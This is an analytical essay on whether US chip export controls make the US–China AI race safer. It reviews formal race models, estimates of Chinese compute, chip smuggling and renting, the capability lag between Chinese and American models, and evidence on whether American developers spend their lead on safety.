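The Δ/e rule treats each country as one team. With more than two teams, Δ is the gap between the top two, whatever their nationality. If both are American, denying chips to China does not change Δ, and the leader has no new reason to be careful. Competition among American firms can also reduce safety directly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. The rule applies to chip controls only if something makes American companies act together, such as a law that binds them all.

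Chip policy conflicts most directly with the assumption of a fixed lead, because it is meant to change how the lead develops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up methods from the leader. The paper's numbers come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of either country's abilities.

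In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less to copy as it gets closer. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, to represent hardware restrictions, adds 1.3 months to that time. Halving diffusion, to represent better protection of methods, adds 2.9 months.

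| Change to the follower | Time to catch a halted leader | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses for as long as it can |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | 29% |
| Growth in research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

These figures suggest that protecting algorithms would do more to make the leader careful than tightening chip controls would. But a follower with as much compute as the leader would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months, even if it copied nothing. Gan's results are therefore consistent with a large benefit from having some chip controls and a small benefit from making them stricter. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that spies can take a substantial part of a lead without getting a complete model, so theft could undo either benefit.

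Real developers also choose their level of safety repeatedly, not just once as in the Armstrong model. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time, and suggest that their results might apply to the United States and China. In their model, disaster becomes possible once the best AI gets ahead of a steadily rising level of safety knowledge. The leader can pause, which lets its rival catch up, or race on to keep its lead. The leader races on if safety knowledge is far behind.

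Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable at moderate levels of risk. A leader with the same lead may therefore be hasty or cautious, depending on what each side expects of the other. The leader also loses its advantage if it pauses, so a government that values the lead for its own sake, as Amodei did in January 2025, has a reason to keep going that is missing from the Armstrong model.

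*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some support to the idea that leaders take more care. In this laboratory experiment, 338 people played a repeated race in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. When both players had just moved safely, the one ahead was less likely to choose an unsafe move. The analysis was not planned in advance, and this result was statistically significant in only some versions of it. The rival's previous move was a more reliable predictor, as players tended to answer an unsafe move with another. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about shared risk.

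The assumption that safety work slows developers down holds up better, though not for every kind of safety work. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers that divide the compute they buy between safety and performance. They note that safety may require little sacrifice where customers insist on it, as with self-driving cars. Developers then stay careful even when they are close together, and a wider lead adds little. Where safety does slow developers down, a modest subsidy for one of them can make the race more dangerous, while a subsidy so large that rivals can barely compete makes a safe outcome nearly certain. This result applies only roughly to chip controls, which raise the laggard's costs instead of lowering the leader's, but it is still a reason not to assume that each extra bit of advantage makes the race a little safer.

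The leader also has to know that it is ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the United States misjudged the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. A leader that thinks it is behind acts as if it were, so a chip control that widens the real lead but makes Chinese progress harder to see might not make American developers more careful.

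The Armstrong model includes only the winner's precautions, though a Chinese developer could cause an accident without winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more, partly because each side then benefits less from its own precautions. In Gan's scenario, a cap on the leader's monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent. But with the follower still racing, it raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in the race and lets an uncontrolled rival catch up when AI is most dangerous.

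## Calculating when the side that is behind takes more risk

Denying China chips could make American developers more careful and still increase the danger, if it led Chinese developers to take bigger gambles. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state that is behind will gamble. Unlike in the Armstrong model, states choose again in every period, and a state that waits may learn to use the technology more safely.

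### Waiting, holding back or gambling

Two states compete to be the first to use a powerful and risky technology. Each has a level of knowledge, from 1 to 3, which both can see. After every period each state has the same fixed chance of rising one level, so a laggard can catch up by luck. In each period a state can do one of three things:

- wait
- deploy a version weaker than the best it can build, which it understands better
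- deploy the most powerful version it can build, at a higher risk of disaster

A state at level 1 has no weaker version to use instead, so it must either wait or take the higher risk. At level 3 the technology is safe and always works, so a state wins if it is the only one to get there.

An attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or fail, in which case the race goes on. The state with the more powerful version tries first, and the order is random if the versions are equally powerful. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −e, where e is enmity.

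Knowledge matters mainly because it makes a given level of power safer. In one example from the paper, a state that deploys its most powerful version has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a state that holds back by one level has a 1 percent chance. A level 2 state can therefore match the power of a level 1 state's most powerful version at one-eleventh of the risk.

### When gambling pays

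The laggard's choice is easiest to see if knowledge almost always advances. Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. If both wait, the leader reaches level 3 and wins, so the laggard gets −e. If the laggard deploys at once, it causes a disaster with probability d. With probability f its attempt fails, and it loses anyway. Gambling is better than waiting when

−d − f × e > −e, which simplifies to e × (1 − f) > d.

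The term 1 − f is the chance that the attempt settles the race, by victory or disaster. The side that is behind therefore gambles only if it is both hostile and capable. If its enmity is below d, it never gambles, no matter how good its technology is.

The table applies this rule to two laggards, using invented numbers, with d at 10 percent. In both cases chip denial lowers the laggard's chance of winning by 15 percentage points and raises its enmity by 0.15.

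| Laggard | Chance that a gamble wins | Enmity | Payoff from waiting | Payoff from gambling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and mildly hostile, before denial | 45% | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 | Waits |
| The same laggard after denial | 30% | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.28 | Gambles |
| Weaker and more hostile, before denial | 20% | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.38 | Gambles |
| The same laggard after denial | 5% | 0.55 | −0.55 | −0.57 | Waits |

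Denying chips leads the capable laggard to start taking the extra risk and the weaker laggard to stop. It doubles the capable laggard's enmity but reduces its chance of settling the race by only about a quarter. For the weaker laggard, it raises enmity by about 38 percent and halves the chance of settling the race.

Stafford and colleagues find that higher enmity either increases the shared risk or leaves it unchanged. Any safety benefit that chip denial has on the Chinese side must therefore come from weakening Chinese developers, not from frightening them. A strict but leaky rule mostly frightens them rather than weakening them.

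### Level, slightly behind or far behind

The weaker laggard in the table is also an example of how catching up can make a race safer. Assume the leader's safer version has a 1 percent risk of disaster and wins 29 percent of the time, while its most powerful version wins 35 percent of the time. Before denial, the leader expects the laggard to gamble, so it deploys its safer version early in the hope of winning first, and the chance of disaster is about 9 percent. If the laggard caught up, both states would use the safer version, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 2 percent. After denial, the laggard has too little hope of winning to gamble, so both states wait until the technology is safe, and the chance of disaster is close to zero.

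A race does not always become safer when the side that is behind catches up. A moderately hostile laggard waits while it is behind, but may start deploying once it draws level and can do so at low risk. Stafford and colleagues prove that shared risk falls when the laggard catches up only if enmity and the laggard's capability are both high enough. Their proof covers a limited range of values, though their computations suggest the pattern is common. They always assume that the states settle on the least dangerous stable outcome, so real races could be worse.

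For chip policy, the model suggests that a capable, hostile China would be more dangerous if held slightly behind than if held far behind, and might also be more dangerous than if it had drawn level. Stafford and colleagues suggest that other countries could make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or helping the leader pull away, but that reducing enmity may work better than either. In their version with three racers, the safest arrangement at intermediate levels of enmity and capability can be two leaders and one laggard, which somewhat resembles two American companies ahead of a Chinese one.

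Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, find that the pressure to race is greatest when the two states are close. In their model, racing carries the same 15 percent risk for any winner, so a state that catches up does not become any safer. The two models do agree about a laggard that is far behind. With the values used earlier for a paused leader and a racing laggard, widening the lead in capability from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the laggard's chance of winning from 38 to 3 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 6 to about 0.4 percent.

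How the laggard falls that far behind also matters. In the Stafford model, the laggard's chance of success does not depend on the size of the leader's lead, but in a race where a laggard eventually gives up, Stafford and colleagues would expect the most corner-cutting when it is close to dropping out. If they are right, tightening chip controls slowly could be riskier than tightening them quickly, because Chinese developers would spend longer near that point.

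### When safer technology leads to riskier choices

Making a technology safer can also increase the danger, because states may then deploy a powerful version that they would have avoided when it was riskier. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

In the paper's example with enmity at 0.3, if the most powerful version has a 21 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states wait while one is ahead and use their safer versions if they draw level. If safety research cuts that risk to 16 percent, both deploy their most powerful versions at every stage. The overall chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's numbers, rises from about 4 to about 17 percent. Further safety improvements then reduce the danger, because the states are already taking the largest risk they can.

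The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who would deploy the dangerous version anyway. In this model, sharing safety research with China is therefore more likely to help if relations are very bad than if they are only fairly bad.

A complete reversal may depend on giving states so few options. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equal AI companies that can adjust their speed in small steps. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the companies kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Instead, the companies shift more compute into making their AI systems stronger, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the cases with more productive safety research, going faster cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

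### Making compute dearer for one side

Because Chinese developers can still get some chips at greater cost, a control works much like a price rise for one competitor. Jensen and colleagues, whose developers split their compute between performance and safety, use two formulas to work out what a change in price does:

- performance = B × (compute for performance)^β
- safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

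A and B measure how productive the developer is, α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, and in another version only the winner can.

If the developers are identical and pay the same price, more expensive compute makes the race safer only when θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer doubles the compute it uses for both safety and performance. Safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 1.5, safety falls by 16 percent because the extra performance adds more risk than the extra safety work removes, so a price rise that makes everyone buy less compute improves safety. If θ is 0.5, safety rises by 19 percent, so a price rise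 reduces safety. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know much less about how safety grows with compute than about how performance does.

This result concerns a worldwide price rise, such as a tax on all chips. Jensen and colleagues also examine subsidies that halve the price for one developer when developers are unequal. If θ is high, subsidizing the more productive developer is safer than subsidizing its rival, because it eases the pressure on the developer most likely to win. If θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the more productive developer is the more dangerous choice. Both developers would otherwise have invested in safety, and the wider gap pushes the less productive one to invest less in it.

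When θ is high, the safest choice is to subsidise nobody, so export controls are probably safer than subsidies because they don't make the leader's compute cheaper. But a very large subsidy is safer than a control, because it also gives the leader plenty of cheap compute to spend on safety.

In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same research, Jensen explains that a small advantage can be "especially bad" for safety because the side that is behind may trade safety for performance to catch up. This finding and the earlier result that an overwhelming advantage makes the race safe together nearly match the conclusion of Stafford and colleagues, though they rest on quite different assumptions. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computing many cases but did not prove them.

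Even if American developers take safety more seriously than Chinese ones, as supporters of chip controls often say, handicapping the less careful side does not always make the race safer in the model. When one developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival expects to lose, it is often safer to subsidise the rival, because the less careful developer takes more risks under pressure, while the more careful one holds back anyway. Favouring the careful developer is reliably safer only if its rival thinks safety is extremely easy and only the winner can cause a disaster.

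### Deploying first for fear of the rival

A state may also deploy early because it expects its rival to do so. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two equal players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human cognitive tasks). The system is safe with probability π, in which case the first to deploy gets a prize V. If it is unsafe, both suffer a disaster of size D. Deploying costs I.

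- Deploying first gives πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- Letting the rival deploy first gives −(1 − π)D.

The disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out, and a state deploys whenever πV exceeds I. Suppose π is 0.8, I is 1 and D is 20. Each state will deploy if the prize is worth more than 1.25, although deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 6.25. Doubling the size of the disaster raises the second threshold to 11.25 and leaves the first unchanged.

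This assumes that restraint achieves nothing because the rival would deploy at once, with the same chance of disaster. A rival that is far behind cannot deploy at once, and Tan argues that a leader who can verify this can go back to weighing the risk of disaster against the prize. Near the end of the race, though, the side that is behind may rush out an unsafe system if it sees that the leader is about to succeed.

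Distrust makes the problem worse. If each side thinks its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, each will think that going first avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2. That is more than the cost of deploying, so each would go first even if the prize were worthless. If chip shortages made Chinese developers careless, or just made Americans think they were careless, American developers would have another reason to hurry.

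Gan models three companies with the same technology and compute, so the model does not directly cover a leader and a laggard. Applied to two companies, its formula for winning the market suggests that arriving a month earlier adds 1.9 percentage points to a company's chance of winning if they are level. The gain for either company falls to 1.5 points if they are a year apart and 0.4 points if they are three years apart. A wide lead therefore reduces the reward for rushing on both sides, but a one-year lead does not reduce it much.

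Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that have the same profits and top speed, but one starts ahead. In the equilibrium with restraint, the follower always goes at full speed until it catches up, because slowing down would make the leader less willing to pause for it. The follower adds no danger while catching up, since only the most advanced AI can cause a disaster in this model. Stafford and colleagues treat the follower as a source of danger too, which explains much of the difference between the two results.

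In this model, more intense competition can make mutual restraint easier, at least between firms that care only about profit and cannot eliminate each other. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety knowledge advances at half of a firm's top speed. If the rate of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety knowledge, firms that start level can sustain restraint only if that rate is at least 0.5. If the rival's progress instead lowers profits at a rate of 1.5, a disaster rate of 0.25 is enough, because each firm then gains less when both race.

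Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that races for six months before its rival can see the results gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work, if the rival was moving at half speed. Chip controls would also make restraint harder. A follower short of chips would take longer to catch up, so the leader would have to pause for longer before both could move at a safe pace. If the United States used controls to stop China from catching up at all, the two would never reach the point where this shared restraint begins.

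## Measuring the lead in chips and in models

In the race models, a leader's caution depends on how far ahead it is. By late 2026 the United States had about seven times as much AI computing capacity as China. The largest known American training run of 2025 used roughly 33 times as much compute as China's largest. Yet the best Chinese AI models were only about four to eight months behind the best American ones. Chip controls affect computing capacity, but a developer can slow down safely only if its AI models are ahead.

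### China's compute from four sources

To add up chips of different generations, researchers convert them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used this unit to estimate the total compute available to Chinese companies in early 2026.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
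| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. Almost half of it comes from 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because that unit doesn't include memory speed. On inference work where an H20 matches an H100, China's legal purchases would equal about 1.7 million H100s.

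Huawei made 78 percent of the Chinese-made compute. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, it depended through 2024 and 2025 on more than 2.9 million processor dies that it obtained from TSMC in violation of the controls. Some of the compute counted as Chinese-made was therefore also obtained by violating the controls.

A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need to train models and serve users, and also reached about 2.8 million. Its author warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

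ChinaTalk puts China's total at about 14 percent of the world's AI compute. Other estimates are lower because they include less of China's compute. *Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses customs records to find that 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Another Epoch AI estimate puts China's share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but it counts only chips that Chinese companies own and excludes smuggled ones.

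These figures describe the stock of chips, and the gap in new production is much wider. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours tighter controls, told the Senate in June 2026 that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected American production that year to equal 6.89 million B300s, a Blackwell-generation Nvidia chip, against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei (Feith 2026, in *AI and the American Dream*). That is a gap of between 43 and 111 to 1. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, a gap of more than 25 to 1. American firms sell part of their output to other countries, so neither ratio shows how fast the two countries' stocks will diverge.

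### How many chips get past the controls

ChinaTalk estimated chip smuggling in 2025 with a simulation that drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values. Its median rose 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, after US prosecutors described a single scheme involving the server maker Super Micro, so the total is poorly known. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median, 660,000, would be about a third of the compute in the country.

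SemiAnalysis reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. The figure, first published in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), excludes legal chips such as the H20. It comes from a database that tracks AI chips from production to destination. SemiAnalysis sells access to the database, so only paying clients can examine the detail, and a striking result helps to advertise it. If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. That is within Epoch AI's range, although the SemiAnalysis total presumably includes most of 2026, and newer chips do more work per watt.

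*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presents some of the firm's evidence from trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is therefore an import from Taiwan in China's figures, but not an export to China in Taiwan's. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Many of these are ordinary servers that China can buy legally, but servers reaching China from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which SemiAnalysis considers too expensive for anything but AI servers. It values the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

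The blogger Erich Grunewald calculates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that $2.5 billion of AI servers need more than 100 megawatts. At that rate, $11 billion of servers would need roughly 440 megawatts, or about 30 percent of SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of that figure depends on earlier years and on private data. Epoch AI found a similar but smaller mismatch for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

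Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long said he saw no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips were reaching China this way. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

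Renting may be the larger of the two leaks. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such renting was generally legal. Its imports were more than three times the roughly 40,000 H200s that, by Grunewald's estimate, have entered mainland China under the case-by-case licences. Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips, but later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

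ChinaTalk estimated rented compute from known data centres, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones. Among the known centres, the largest uncertainty was a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Malaysia. Rented chips were probably as useful for training as chips in China, at least until the November 2026 rule restricted large clusters. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use them for large training runs, because data takes time to travel between countries. But the distance to the developer matters little, because during training chips mostly exchange data with one another inside a data centre.

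### The largest training run

A country's total number of chips is a weak indicator of the strongest model it can train, because many companies share the chips. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers.

Epoch AI also estimates how many calculations developers used to train particular models, and scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The table shows some of its figures for 2025.

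| Model | Developer | Release | Training calculations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | July | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba (China) | September | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Grok 4 used 33 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, though Epoch AI calls the compute figures for both models speculative. This ratio exaggerates the American lead in models. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4 and scored only 2.3 points lower, with less than 1 percent of the compute.

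China as a whole has enough chips for a training run as large as Grok 4's. An H100 working at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed does about 400 trillion calculations a second, so about 160,000 of them, or 6 percent of ChinaTalk's total, could finish the run in three months. It is harder for a Chinese developer to get that many chips in one place and spare them from serving customers. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

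### Months between comparable models

The US government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls.

Its method, set out in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ:

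- chance that the model solves the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated θ and δ from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4 on CAISI's scale. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4's.

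V4 was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. The choice matters because some tests are too easy to separate the best models. V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 on one mathematics contest, but they scored 44 and 78 percent on an unpublished software test. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its figure more credible than DeepSeek's. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent, but a difference in percentage scores can be small just because both models are close to the maximum.

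Chinese models may be further behind in cyberattacks than in general ability. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that the best open-weight model matched the cybersecurity performance of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

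Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla also puts the gap at four months for Chinese open-weight models.

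Analysts disagree partly because they convert scores into months differently. Epoch AI's four months correspond to an average gap of 8 index points, but Epoch AI also finds that the best score rises by 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points would take about seven months. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can match a Chinese model to the next higher-scoring American model, the next lower-scoring one, or a smooth trend line. Companies release models months apart, so the three methods can give quite different answers.

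All these estimates compare released models. The true lead is longer if American developers hold back stronger models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, for longer than Chinese developers do. Even so, the six-month pause that Amodei imagined would use up most or all of a lead of four to eight months.

### Converting a chip gap into months

Developers find ways to train equally good models with less compute each year. A laggard can therefore match the leader's present model once better methods have made up for its shortage of chips:

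- months = 12 × ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

If training efficiency triples each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about 25 months (12 × ln 10 ÷ ln 3) to match the leader's current model, or 12 months if efficiency grows tenfold each year.

Estimates of the gain in efficiency vary widely. According to Epoch AI's data, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored higher than the original GPT-4 of two years earlier with about a sixth of the training compute, which implies a gain of at least 2.5-fold a year. In January 2025 Amodei estimated the gain at about fourfold a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year, which is faster than for any other transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That cost is the price of using a model, and it is falling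 partly because chips are getting cheaper, so the gain in training efficiency is probably smaller.

| Gap in compute | Threefold gain | Fourfold gain | Tenfold gain | 13-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 (total capacity) | 21 months | 17 months | 10 months | 9 months |
| 10 to 1 | 25 months | 20 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| 33 to 1 (largest training run) | 38 months | 30 months | 18 months | 16 months |

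Every figure in the table is higher than the lag of four to eight months that testers find. One reason is that the formula assumes the laggard's compute stays the same. If Chinese compute also doubled every year, a fourfold annual gain would become eightfold, and a gap of 7 to 1 would equal a lag of 11 months instead of 17. The measured lag is also shorter because Chinese developers can learn directly from American models, and because American developers use much of their extra compute to serve customers.

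### How much of the gap the controls caused

China would have fewer chips than the United States even without controls. According to Epoch AI, only about 18 percent of AI compute has gone to countries other than the United States and China, including rich countries in Europe and Asia that could buy freely for most of the period. Money is part of the explanation, because China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

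Chinese orders give a rough idea of what the controls held back. The Institute for Progress reports that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, and compares this to the compute of one developer the size of OpenAI. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so two million would raise ChinaTalk's total from 2.8 to 4.8 million. If the United States has 72 percent of the world's 20 million, the American lead in chips would fall from about 5 to 1 to 3 to 1. The lag given by the formula would then shrink by about five months with a fourfold efficiency gain, or two and a half months with a 13-fold gain.

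This calculation probably overstates the effect of a single year's sales. Nvidia reportedly had only 700,000 H200s in stock, and some buyers would have stopped renting or smuggling chips. The effect could be larger over several years, though. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

The controls explain more of the gap in chip quality. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculate that loosening the rules cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from a factor of 23.6 to a factor of 3.54.

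Feith says leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly named limited access to advanced chips as their major constraint. A shortage of talent explains little of the lead, since even he says China has world-class engineers.

Feith also accuses Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means asking a rival's model many questions and training their own model on the answers. Distillation narrows the gap in models but not in chips. If it is as common as he says, the measured lag understates how far behind Chinese developers would be on their own, and American companies could widen their lead by blocking distillation. This fits Gan's finding that protecting methods would slow a follower more than tightening hardware limits would.

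### DeepSeek's 2025 models as a test

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index. American models passed that level between September and December 2024, so R1 was one to four months behind.

That could mean that chips matter little or, as Amodei argued, that training costs were falling on trend. But DeepSeek may also have benefited from chips the controls barely weakened, or from training on American models' answers. There is a strong case that the controls were weak, because China bought about 116,000 H800s before the 2023 rule stopped their sale.

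DeepSeek's later models help separate these readings. If chips mattered little, DeepSeek should have kept up as the rules tightened. But V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored at the end of March, which put DeepSeek eight months behind. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all released models scoring about 145 between July and December 2025, while the best American score rose from 147 to 154. CAISI's earlier tests, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, also found DeepSeek behind in performance, cost and security.

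This pattern suggests that the controls began to constrain Chinese developers once the H800s had aged, but each score is uncertain by about three points either way, and American companies' greater spending could have produced the same result. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in 2026, which suggests that the slowdown was temporary.

DeepSeek may have responded to scarcity by becoming more efficient. CAISI found DeepSeek's 2025 models more expensive to use than American ones, but in 2026 V4 cost less than the closest American model on five of seven tests. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so American developers can study how it achieved those savings and apply the same methods to far more chips.

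## Checking whether American developers use the lead for safety

The American lead of four to eight months in AI models lowers the danger only if somebody spends part of it on caution. In the Armstrong model a larger lead makes the leader more careful, but a real company can also use its lead to earn money or to get further ahead. Three kinds of evidence would show that American developers are spending the lead on safety:

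- They hold back finished models until they have tested them.
- They move compute from building stronger models to safety research.
- They accept a binding limit on how fast they improve their models.

Holding back a finished model protects the public from misuse, but its developer can keep training the next one. A delayed release therefore gives safety researchers more time only if training slows too.

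### Held-back models and a dropped promise

American developers held back some models in 2026, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

The government also considered making delays routine. The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that a draft executive order would have required 90 days of testing before release. President Trump put off signing it after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI, according to PPC Land. The order he signed on 2 June instead asks companies to submit models voluntarily, 30 days before release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)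 reports that in August the White House announced it had finished the details, but would not reveal them or say when companies would start using them. A 90-day wait could have used up three months of the lead in released models, while a 30-day wait uses up one at most.

Anthropic made the clearest promise to slow down. From 2023, its safety policy committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, although American models were still months ahead of Chinese ones. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, cited this decision when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

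### An attempt to slow down together

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global slowdown of automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

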